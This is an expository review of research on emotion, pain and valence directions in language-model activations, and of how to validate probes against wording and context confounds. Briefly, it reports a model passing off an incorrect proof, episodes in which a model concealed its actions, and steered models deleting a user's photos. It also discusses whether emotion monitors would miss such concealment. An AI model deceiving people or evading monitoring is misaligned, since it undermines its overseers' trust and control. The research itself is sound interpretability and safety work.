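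Devbunova's first probes failed the format control, and one of Said and colleagues' sentiment directions for Yoruba failed the length control. Each control tests one rival explanation, so a direction could pass all six and still follow something that none of them tests.

### Classifiers and meaningless labels

A classifier with enough adjustable parameters can learn any labels. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset, so with activations of 2,048 numbers it can generally separate up to 2,049 texts perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers therefore test probes on texts held back from training. This test does not help if the probe memorised something that also occurs in the held-back texts.

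Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right in new sentences only by having memorised which word has which label. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

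$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Probes with hidden layers identified parts of speech about as accurately as linear probes, but they learned the random labels much better, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Considering selectivity could also change how a model's layers compared. Probes on the first layer of the model ELMo were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but far less selective.

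The random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. Shuffling the labels of a thousand stories individually would leave any probe at chance on new stories, no matter how much it had memorised. A closer counterpart for emotion stories would give each topic a random emotion, so that every story about an eviction notice is labelled "proud". If a probe could learn these labels, its accuracy on the real emotions might come partly from recognising topics. Memorised details of this sort may also be why Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for lasting emotion failed on ordinary documents.

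A difference of means has no weights to fit, so it cannot memorise individual examples in the same way. But it includes every average difference between the groups, and Noël's coin flips showed that even a direction without meaningful labels can separate some test items. Hollowell used shuffled labels more narrowly, to test whether his correlations were due to luck. He randomly reassigned the human ratings of 45 emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched the correlations he had found for valence or arousal. This rules out luck but not vocabulary, because the stories for different emotions use different words however the ratings are assigned.

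### A search for truth without labels

The best-known case of a probe finding the wrong feature comes from research on truth. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model treats as true without telling the probe any answers. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", so that exactly one version was true. They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the effect of the answer word itself, and trained a probe to give probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two versions were true. The probe minimised

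$$\mathcal L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Across six models, the probes were on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that truth is only one of many features that fit this formula. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero, even though its output would not depend on which answer was true. In experiments on film reviews, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes often separated the prompts by the added word rather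 than by the sentiment of the review. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often predicted her opinion.

In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial fix. They sorted the activations into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, which reduced the influence of distractors such as the added words. They noted that this does not separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Truth should be consistent, but other features are too, which means a consistent direction may not represent truth. Similarly, a principal component named "valence" because pleasant words lie at one end may represent something else.

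### Changing one number in a prompt

The strictest control for wording is to leave it almost unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompt templates with a blank for a number, such as one in which a user has taken a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. Filling the blank with a safe or a dangerous dose gives two prompts that differ only in that number. The readings at the colon before the Assistant's answer changed with the dose.

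In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and wants help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference between the doses at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is largest at the colon. Vocabulary can't explain this because neither "1" nor "8" is a frightening word, so the model has to combine the number with the drug.

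But the larger dose also makes the situation more urgent and more medical, so a direction for urgency would pass the same test. A direction that grew with the size of any number would also pass, unless a larger number is good news in some of the templates. The templates are strong evidence that a direction depends on meaning, but weaker evidence about which meaning.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 scenarios that do not name the intended emotion. In the scenario for "desperate", a user who has been unemployed for 18 months has just received an eviction notice, and in the one for "sad", a user's dog has died. Readings at the colon were generally high for the intended emotion. The scenarios are less strict than the templates because they still contain emotional language. The user in the "loving" scenario feels "grateful" every morning, and the user in the "angry" scenario wants to scream.

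Hollowell tried the 12 scenarios on Gemma 2, and the intended emotion had the highest reading in none of them. The likely reason is the uneven spread of activations. Activations do not scatter evenly around zero. They share a large common part $\mu$, which contributes a fixed amount to the reading on each emotion $e$:

$$\frac{h \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert} = \frac{\mu \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert} + \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}.$$

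Suppose this offset is 12 for "stubborn" and 3 for "afraid". A frightening scenario that adds 5 to "afraid" and nothing to "stubborn" then scores 8 on "afraid" and 12 on "stubborn". Hollowell found large offsets of this kind. When he subtracted each vector's average over the 12 scenarios, the intended emotion was among the 15 highest in every scenario. He chose this correction after the stricter test had failed, so he treats the improvement as only a clue. He also took his readings at the end of the user's message, where Sofroniew and colleagues had found a weaker link to the answer that followed.

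The Tylenol templates avoid the problem of offsets, because they compare readings on the same emotion.

### Emotional stories without emotion words

A larger set of texts can test whether emotion words are necessary. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, argues that research on emotion in language models has relied on texts that name the emotion. He includes the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues, which is too harsh because their prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Hollowell read 300 of the stories he had generated with the same prompt. None named its own emotion, and 298 clearly depicted it.

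Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short vignettes for eight emotions, such as rage, grief and admiration. Each emotion appears in six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal and medical failure. Every vignette has a neutral partner with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one pair, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals. In the neutral version, papers on the table show six automatic deposits and a gain of 4%. Another 48 texts test whether a probe responds to vivid description instead of emotion. They describe things like a lathe machining brass in vivid detail, with nothing at stake for anyone.

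He checked the vignettes with three existing tools. A sentiment word list scored the emotional versions as about three times as negative as the neutral ones, but because of words like "death" and "wrong", not names of emotions. A second list, which links words to particular emotions, barely distinguished the eight emotions. A neural classifier rated the emotional versions as more emotional, with an average probability of 0.44 against 0.24, but identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

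These checks support Keeman's claim that a probe cannot separate the pairs by emotion keywords, but they don't show that separating them requires understanding the situation. All three tools were ready-made, whereas a probe is trained on the vignettes. It can learn that "withdrawal" and "died" belong to the emotional side, because removing the stakes from a story also removes the words for them. A fairer comparison would be a classifier trained on word counts from the same vignettes.

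Keeman's earlier paper, *Whether, Not Which*, tested six Llama and Gemma models with a smaller set of 96 vignettes, each paired with a neutral text. Probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in every model, with detection scores of at least 0.999. When he tested the probe on 24 vivid but unemotional narratives, it gave them an average 0.04 probability of being emotional, so vivid detail does not explain the result. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words. The score fell from 0.999 to 0.933 in the smallest instruction-tuned model and from 1.000 to 0.989 in the least affected one.

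These results refute the idea that models merely spot words that name emotions. The paper concludes that they refute keyword spotting more generally, but detection reached its ceiling within the first 9% to 38% of the layers, where the model has combined relatively little context. One would also expect this early ceiling if the vocabulary of the situation were enough for detection.

The probes lost some accuracy when tested on a different type of text. Those trained on texts with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the vignettes, while those trained on the vignettes scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on the other texts. A direction extracted from texts without emotion words may therefore work better on unfamiliar conversations. In four of the six models, activations also grouped more by the set a text came from than by its emotion. Crowd workers wrote one set and a psychologist wrote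 the other, so differences in style may have contributed as much as the emotion words did.

The smaller set was not enough to determine whether the models represented emotion or topic, because its statistical test could reliably detect only cosine differences of 0.009 or more, and the observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005. Keeman therefore doubled the number of situations in the larger set. The larger set still has a single author and no category for desperation, and all its vignettes are in English and in the third person. Researchers can nevertheless use it to test directions extracted from other texts, as Kalfus (2026) did in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* for emotion vectors in Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6.

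### What the words already contain

Hollowell ran the kind of baseline that the vignettes lack. He repeated his extraction but replaced each token's activation at layer 31 with its *static embedding*, the starting vector that is the same wherever the token appears. The average of these embeddings doesn't depend on word order or context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same result.

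| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of the whole geometry to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the geometry is therefore present before the model has processed a sentence. Emotion names were banned from the stories, but frightened characters still tremble and happy ones laugh, and averages of such words are enough to place "afraid" next to "scared".

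The layers may improve the correlation with valence by a little or a lot. With only 45 rated emotions, a correlation of 0.48 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.68, which overlaps the interval from 0.54 to 0.85 at layer 31. Both correlations use the same emotions, so the overlap does not prove that they are equal.

For arousal the gap is much wider, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build the arousal dimension. That may be right, but the correlation of 0.18 is for the second component alone. His results for layer 26 show that arousal can lie mostly on another component, and the same might be true in the static embeddings. A direct test would look for the combination of components that best predicts arousal, as he did at some layers.

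The baseline also shows why agreement with human ratings is weak evidence on its own. People in the 1977 study rated emotion words, so a method that averages word meanings should agree with their ratings to some extent, even if the model cannot infer an emotion from a situation. Hollowell cites Hollis and Westbury (2016), who found that valence, but not arousal, was among the leading components of ordinary word vectors. This weakness is also why Sofroniew and colleagues treated the agreement as only a sanity check.

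A direction that starts from word meanings can still represent valence, because word meanings are part of a model's information about emotion and later layers can add context. The Tylenol templates test for the contribution of context, because the static embeddings of the two prompts differ only by a digit. A study that reports human-like geometry can run the embedding baseline with little compute and report how much the layers add.

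### Where the readings peak

Researchers can also find out what a direction responds to by searching a large body of text for its highest readings. Sofroniew and colleagues did this and found passages that fit the emotions. To see which token in such a passage has the highest reading, Hollowell ran his 171 vectors over 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, and counted how often the peak fell on a numeral, punctuation or another symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the".

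Of the 171 vectors, 90 (52.6%) had their highest reading on a numeral, punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace, or function word. Numerals accounted for 21.1% of all 171 peaks, punctuation and symbols for 13.5%, whitespace for 11.7% and function words for 6.4%. Over the 20 highest-ranking windows for each vector, the combined rate was 48.4%. Many of the highest-ranking passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. They contained contractions such as "didn't", or numbers from citations and figures, and both vectors had high readings on a patent for a combustion engine.

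In a comparison with 200 random directions, the random directions peaked on such tokens more often than the emotion vectors did (66.0% of the time against 51.5%). Some tokens evidently have extreme activations that give high readings on almost any direction. The comparison is less precise than the number of emotion vectors suggests, because related vectors share their peaks. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family have the same top token, a numeral in one document.

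A peak on an uninformative token may not be an error either. Many of the numerals come from a chat dataset that replaces people's names with codes such as "NAME_1", and they appear where someone is, for instance, overjoyed. Tigges and colleagues found earlier that models partly summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation and names. Hollowell's count cannot show whether a peak reflects such a summary or is accidental. He suggests altering the activations only at these positions to see whether the emotional readings elsewhere persist.

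One of Hollowell's results counts against the idea that the vectors detect emotion words. Among the top 20 documents for each vector, a total of 148 contained the name of the emotion, and the peak fell on that word in only nine. Hollowell rightly presents this as a sign that peaks are unreliable for locating an emotion, but a vector that mainly detected the emotion's name should have peaked there much more often.

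The fear vectors may follow a different surface feature, the description of physical symptoms. Hollowell took 16 vectors for emotions such as "frightened", "scared" and "unnerved" and examined the 20 highest-ranking windows for each. These 320 places contained only 72 distinct peaks, and he describes the family as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" at this extreme. The story prompt may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to convey emotions through physical sensations and body language. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a newer collection of test sentences, excludes more than emotion words. Its filter rejects any sentence with one of 71 terms, 22 of which are bodily or expressive cues and related wording, such as "tight jaw", "teary eyes" and "nervously". Testing a fear direction on such sentences could show how far it depends on stock descriptions of frightened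 people, although the filter's general list does not cover racing hearts.

A direction's peak readings are also its least typical. Hollowell found that, for every emotion, the average reading on the stories used to extract its vector was at least one standard deviation above the average on ordinary text, and the median gap was about two. Because the vectors came from those same stories, this shows that the readings stand out from ordinary text, but not that they measure the right thing. For monitoring, it suggests averaging readings over a passage rather than raising an alarm because of one token.

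### Emotions or situations

Even perfect control of wording would not separate emotions from the situations they usually occur in. For example, people tend to be desperate when they have run out of options. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that directions named after emotions may be tracking situations such as "few options left" or "someone is watching". Human writers describe these situations in emotional language, so a direction computed from emotional stories would pick them up. Her paper reinterprets results that Anthropic published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and contains no new measurements.

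In one of those results, the model tried to prove something that could not be proved. The reading on "desperate" rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when it doubted the trick. Readings on "hopeful" and "satisfied" then went up as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds it hard to explain the rise in "satisfied" as an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. On her account, the readings track whether the situation offers a way forward.

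But the wrong proof is not strong evidence for this. People are also satisfied with wrong answers when they believe they are right or expect to get away with them. An emotion that follows the apparent situation would give the same readings here as a representation of that situation.

Peiris's argument about coverage is harder to answer. The 171 emotion vectors span only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a change in the model's activations that is perpendicular to all of them leaves every emotion reading unchanged. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "avoiding suspicion", to analyse two episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, but did not report emotion readings. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were active, emotion vectors would miss behaviour that a safety team needs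 to detect. She also suggests computing the cosines between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which requires no new experiment. For a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the ten nearest emotion vectors had cosines of only about 0.13.

Flat readings would show that the emotion vectors are incomplete, but not that "desperate" measures a lack of options instead of desperation. Testing that would require texts that vary the two independently, with one character who has no options left but is calm and another who has plenty but is desperate. The original stories partly separate the two, because each of the 100 topics appears with every emotion. But the prompt allowed the writer to convey the emotion through the circumstances, so a desperate tenant with an eviction notice may have no savings while a calm one has a second flat. A new set of stories could fix those circumstances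 in advance and vary only how the character reacts to them.

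## Which state the direction names, and whose

Stories that hold a character's circumstances constant could separate desperation from a lack of options. They would not show that a "desperate" direction measures desperation rather than fear or sadness, which people also feel when they lack options. They also would not show whose desperation it measures.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that a test can fail in two ways. It lacks *convergent validity* if its results don't match those of a different method for the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if they match measures of other traits too closely. They checked for both kinds of validity by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations into one table.

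For activations, the traits are named states and the methods are ways of extracting a direction. For example, one could extract a direction for "afraid" and one for "sad" from stories, then do the same from dialogues, take readings with all four directions on the same new conversations, and correlate the readings. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Afraid, stories | Sad, stories | Afraid, dialogues | Sad, dialogues |
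|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid, stories | (0.95) | | | |
| Sad, stories | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| Afraid, dialogues | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Sad, dialogues | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.55 | (0.91) |

The values in parentheses are split-half reliabilities. The "afraid" directions from stories and dialogues correlate at 0.70, and the "sad" directions at 0.65, so the two sources give similar directions for the same state. Both values exceed the correlations between "afraid" and "sad", so the directions also distinguish the two states, though only by a small margin when both directions come from stories.

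The directions for "afraid" and "sad" correlate at 0.60 when both come from stories, but only at 0.30 or 0.35 when one comes from stories and the other from dialogues. Much of their apparent similarity therefore comes from using the same kind of text. A researcher who had only stories might conclude from the 0.60 that the model barely distinguishes fear from sadness.

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as independent as possible, and two sets of stories written by the same language model hardly meet that standard. Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between story vectors and dialogue vectors, which is evidence of convergence. Judging how well the vectors discriminate between states would also require correlations between different states, such as "afraid" from stories and "nervous" from dialogues.

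### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that separates pain from other unpleasant states. They count grief and humiliation as pain, as well as injury. Their main material is 200 sentences ending in "I feel:", with twenty in each of ten categories. The five painful categories are physical injury, loss, humiliation or exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The five control categories are fear, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. Examples include "The knife slices into my finger" for pain and "The footsteps behind me get closer" for fear.

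The researchers took activations at the final colon and subtracted the average for all the controls from the average for the painful sentences. They then removed the main components of variation among the controls, which is a stricter version of neutral-text cleanup. The resulting direction should capture what painful sentences share beyond threat or general unpleasantness.

They did this in 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Detection scores on held-out sentences ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, and models that had only been pretrained did about as well as those trained to follow instructions. The direction also separated pain from exciting, pleasant experiences, so arousal doesn't explain the result. In every model, sentences that described an injury but stated that the person felt nothing had lower readings than the painful sentences and higher ones than the other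 controls, so the direction responds to injury to some extent.

Tagliabue and colleagues built the pain direction twice, once from naturally written sentences and once from a rigid template in which only a word or two changed. The two versions give part of a Campbell and Fiske table, with cosines in place of correlations. They also recomputed the directions with the same contrast for every state. The two right-hand columns cover 23 of the models.

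| Pair of directions | Original contrasts | All against neutral sentences | All against the pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (natural) and pain (template) | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pain (natural) and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Pain (natural) and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

In every column, the two pain directions resemble each other more than the natural pain direction resembles fear or negative emotion. But how distinct pain looks depends on the contrast. The cosines on the left are low partly because the calculation subtracts the fear and anger sentences from the painful ones, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. Against neutral sentences, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is (0.77 compared with 0.66). Both contrasts are valid, but the neutral one includes the unpleasantness of pain, while the other measures only what pain adds to unpleasantness.

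Under the original contrasts, the direction is closest to sadness, with a cosine of 0.38. Shame may be closer still, but the study has no control for it because it counts humiliation and failure as pain. The words that the direction makes more probable include "hurt" and "pain", but also "shame", "guilt" and "worthless". When the researchers steered the models with the direction on neutral prompts, the models wrote that they were failures or unloved and hardly ever mentioned a body.

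*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the same result with the same method. At about the strength used in the original study, nine of ten completions contained a word such as "guilty" or "stupid". None of the 160 completions across all the directions and strengths tested contained a word for physical pain. "Worthlessness" would describe this evidence at least as well as "pain". Whether worthlessness counts as a kind of pain depends on one's theory of pain. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which two psychologists meant different things by "aggressive".

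The separation of pain from the controls is also weaker evidence than it looks, because vocabulary alone can separate neighbouring states well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with averages of static word vectors, much as Hollowell did for emotions. These averages separated pain from the controls with held-out scores of 0.85 to 0.88. In stories that never named the emotion, they also separated each of twelve emotions from the others, with scores of 0.84 to 0.88.

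Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the test with four sets of static vectors and got similar scores. They then looked for properties of the pain direction that the static vectors lack. One is the convergence of the template and natural directions, which had a cosine of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in the static vectors. The other is how the pain direction behaves in conversations.

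### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

The researchers wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for instance by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, or threatening to shut it down. In others the user is suffering, and the rest are neutral. The researchers chose the mistreatment situations from those that models were most averse to in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety. They took each reading at the last token before the reply and expressed it in standard deviations from that model's average.

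| Direction | Harm to the model | User's suffering | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The pain reading was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models. This gap was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and +0.30 in the static vectors, so word meanings alone do not produce it. Readings for fear and negative emotion rose in both cases, slightly more for the user's suffering. Threats of shutdown had a high reading on fear (+0.70) and a modest one on pain (+0.23), which fits the difference between a threat and a present harm.

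The category of users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm or a kidney stone, had the lowest pain reading of all 21 categories, at −1.43, while casual chat scored higher. This could not happen if the direction represented the concept of pain wherever it occurs. Tagliabue and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the direction represents the state of the one who is harmed rather than pain as a topic.

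The choice of contrast could also explain the gap. The opposite end of the pain direction promotes words such as "calm" and "concern", which suit a reply to someone with a kidney stone. The pain reading comes just before the reply, so it may be low because the model is about to express concern. Fear, negative emotion and sadness would not show this effect to the same degree, because their directions contrast those states with neutral sentences only. Measuring the same conversations with a pain direction built against neutral sentences would show how much of the gap depends on the contrast.

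Two further tests narrow down what the direction responds to. The harmful messages address the model as "you", whereas the suffering users talk about themselves, so the researchers added kind messages addressed to the model. These averaged −0.03, well below the harmful messages but well above the neutral conversations. Being addressed personally may therefore account for about two-fifths of the rise from neutral to harmful. The researchers also turned insults around, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain reading lost about half of its rise above neutral although the words hardly changed, which is good evidence that the target of the insult matters. The drop also fits the explanation from concern, since a user who berates himself invites a comforting reply.

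Ferrara tested the self-directed response independently in three models. It appeared in some early and middle layers, most clearly in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, but results from the late layers contradicted it. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted their directions late in the network, so the response to harm aimed at the model is less settled than the agreement among 25 models suggests.

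### The relief button

Animals in pain will work for a painkiller and may give up something else they want in exchange for it. Tagliabue and colleagues built a comparable test for three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first finetuned the models to stop answering that an AI feels no pain. Each model then talked with a user and had to press one of two buttons. One was described as relieving the model's pain, sometimes with a drawback such as deleting photos of the user's children, and the other often did nothing. While the model chose, the researchers steered it with the pain direction, steered it with random directions of the same length, or did not steer it. In half of the trials with the pain direction, pressing the relief button switched the steering off.

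Steering with pain made the models much more likely to do harm. Without steering, the 32-billion model never chose relief that would delete the photos. It did so in 55% of trials under the pain direction and in 15% under random directions. The rest of the experiment rules out the explanation that the model accepted harm in order to end its pain. When relief had no downside, the model pressed the relief button in 86% of trials without steering and in only 56% under the pain direction. When the option deleted the photos without promising relief, the model chose it more often, in 75% of trials.

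After a first press, the model pressed again more often if steering was still on, but the difference was nearly as large with random directions (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58). The model was reacting to steering itself, not to relief from pain.

The next table gives the share of trials in which the 32-billion model chose the first option.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
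|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Agree with a false claim or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

Fear and pain clearly have different effects. Sadness is harder to tell apart from pain because it produced many of the same choices when the alternative was to do nothing. Only the lamp separated the two sharply. Without it, "pain" might have looked like a stronger dose of sadness.

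Steering does not seem to give the model a preference for harm either. On 52% of prompts, the steered model chose the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. General confusion does not explain this, because the model answered factual questions as accurately as before. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction weakens the model's avoidance of harm, perhaps as inescapable pain makes animals passive.

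The effect appears only at a particular steering strength. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button came first. In 140 unsteered conversations where users insulted or gaslit the model, it never pressed the button that deletes the photos, although such conversations raise the pain reading. Removing the direction changed nothing visible in 24 of the 25 models, but those models had shown no distress for the removal to reduce.

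The finetuning is less of a limitation than it first appeared. Ferrara ran the choice between the photos and the lamp with and without it, and the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials when steered towards pain and in 16% to 29% when steered towards sadness. The experiment thus supports discriminant validity in one respect, since the pain direction has effects that its neighbours lack. It does not support calling the direction "pain", because the steered models did not seek relief, which is one of the behaviours that most clearly distinguish pain from other states.

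### A welfare axis from rewards

The contrast may explain why steering toward pain did not make the model seek relief. A direction that leaves out whatever pain shares with fear, anger and disgust may also leave out the unpleasantness that makes an animal want pain to stop. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied a direction for negative valence instead. Tagliabue and colleagues borrowed their test, in which a steered model can call an unexplained reset tool that removes the steering. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model used the tool on 21% to 35% of turns when steered toward negative valence, 2% to 5% when steered toward pain, and 7% to 9% when steered along random directions. The valence figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough.

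Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a similar direction without using emotional text. They used reinforcement learning to train models to navigate a maze with emotionally neutral tiles, some carrying a reward and others a punishment. They then used the models' activations to compute one direction for the rewarded paths and another for the punished ones, and the two were nearly opposite. The punishment direction made words for failure and impossibility more probable, and it lined up with directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers, refuse requests and keep going back over their work.

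Swapping the rewarded and punished tiles did not change these effects, so they do not come from the tiles' meaning. The vectors also worked in models that were never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses a dimension that already existed in the model. They call it *functional welfare*, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals, and make no claim about experience.

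A maze and a collection of emotional stories are very different methods, yet both lead to a contrast between good and bad, which is the kind of convergence Campbell and Fiske asked for. It is less clear that welfare is the right name for this contrast. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph and the user replies +1 or −1. In Qwen3-8B, they took the average activation after the words that satisfied the rule and subtracted the average before them. They interpret the result as *value*, the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

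The value direction behaves much like the welfare one. On competition mathematics problems, readings were lower in attempts where the model went back and corrected itself, and they dropped just before the corrections. Steering towards low value made the model correct itself more often, while steering towards high value made it more confident and led it to explain its code less thoroughly. A low reading could therefore reflect things going badly, an expectation of failure, or simply uncertainty.

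Han and colleagues found that their direction separates right from wrong answers even among answers given with similar confidence, which counts against the last possibility. A task in which an agent has failed many times and has just discovered a method that will work could separate welfare from value, because the agent's record is bad but its prospects are good. Taking readings on both directions in the same model at that point would show whether they differ.

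### The speaker and the character

The pain study did not settle whose state the direction tracks, because the network, the Assistant character and the next speaker coincide in an ordinary chat. Sofroniew and colleagues separated some of these for emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly assigned emotion, and extracted four sets of vectors: the person's emotion and the AI's emotion, each on the person's turns and on the AI's turns.

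The vectors grouped by role in the conversation, not by character. The vector for the AI's emotion on the AI's turns had almost the same direction as the vector for the person's emotion on the person's turns. Both describe the current speaker and, as noted earlier, are nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the other party. Replacing the two characters with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. The model appears to have one set of directions for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, and to reuse both sets for anyone.

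The original story vectors are closer to those for the present speaker, but no "afraid" vector is specific to the Assistant. Only the token at which one takes a reading ties it to the Assistant, and even that is not always enough, because a speaker may be talking about somebody else. In sentences such as "Person A is calm but Person B is angry", the vector for a person's emotion became active again in later layers when the text mentioned that person a second time.

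The colon before the Assistant's reply is the most useful place to take a reading. Sofroniew and colleagues tested it with eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would show, such as a message from a user who has chest pains but is sure they are nothing. Readings at the colon were barely correlated with those at the end of the user's message (0.11). The colon readings correlated more strongly with the emotion of the reply (0.87) than the end-of-message readings did (0.59). Readings for "loving" rose at the colon in every case, whatever the user felt.

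The exact correlations deserve little weight, because there are only eight prompts and many emotions rise and fall together. They still support attributing the reading at the colon to the coming reply rather than to the user. But preparing a reply in a certain tone does not mean the Assistant is in the matching state, since a model about to write a villain's lines would presumably show the villain's anger at the colon too.

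Tagliabue and colleagues found the same ambiguity. When they swapped the roles, so that the Assistant did the insulting and the user was about to answer, the pain reading was as high as before (+0.46). The reading was also almost the same whether the model was playing a nurse, Marie Curie, a talking teapot or a masochist. When the insults were lines between two characters in a user's book, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth. These results are consistent with a direction that represents the state of whoever is addressed and speaks next.

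One result points slightly the other way. Threats that apply only to an AI, such as being shut down, gave a somewhat lower reading when the model played a human or an object. The drop was about 0.09 and appeared in 16 of 25 models. But Tagliabue and colleagues could not tell whether the models had taken on the characters, since a single line of dialogue assigned each role and the pretrained models often repeated it. They draw no conclusion about whether the direction belongs to the model, the Assistant or the character.

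### How long a state lasts

People can stay angry while they talk about something else. To look for a similarly lasting state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues trained the logistic-regression probe that, as noted earlier, failed on ordinary documents. Each training dialogue began with a description of a character's emotion, and the dialogues differed in how the character handled it.

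| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues (chance: 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The pattern of these scores counts against a lasting state, even though the probe can identify emotions that the character is hiding or that have nothing to do with the conversation. Accuracy is lowest in the neutral conversations, where a lasting state would be the only thing to detect. If the probe were detecting a signal that is always present, its accuracy should not fall by half when the topic is neutral, or be highest when the character is discussing others.

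The probe's readings on ordinary documents were also very low overall. The held-out dialogues could not have revealed its failure there, because they came from the same prompts as the training dialogues. A writer model asked for a secretly angry character may use the same phrases every time, and a probe that learns those phrases will succeed on new dialogues produced in the same way. Each dialogue also opened with a description of the emotion, which attention could have carried into the later turns. Researchers should therefore test a probe on texts that nobody wrote for the purpose before they name what it measures.

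Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation for situations in which a character shows a different emotion from the expected one, such as staying outwardly calm when anger would be natural. A probe for hidden anger could therefore be misnamed, because it may be detecting the concealment together with the situation, even if the model has no continuous signal for anger.

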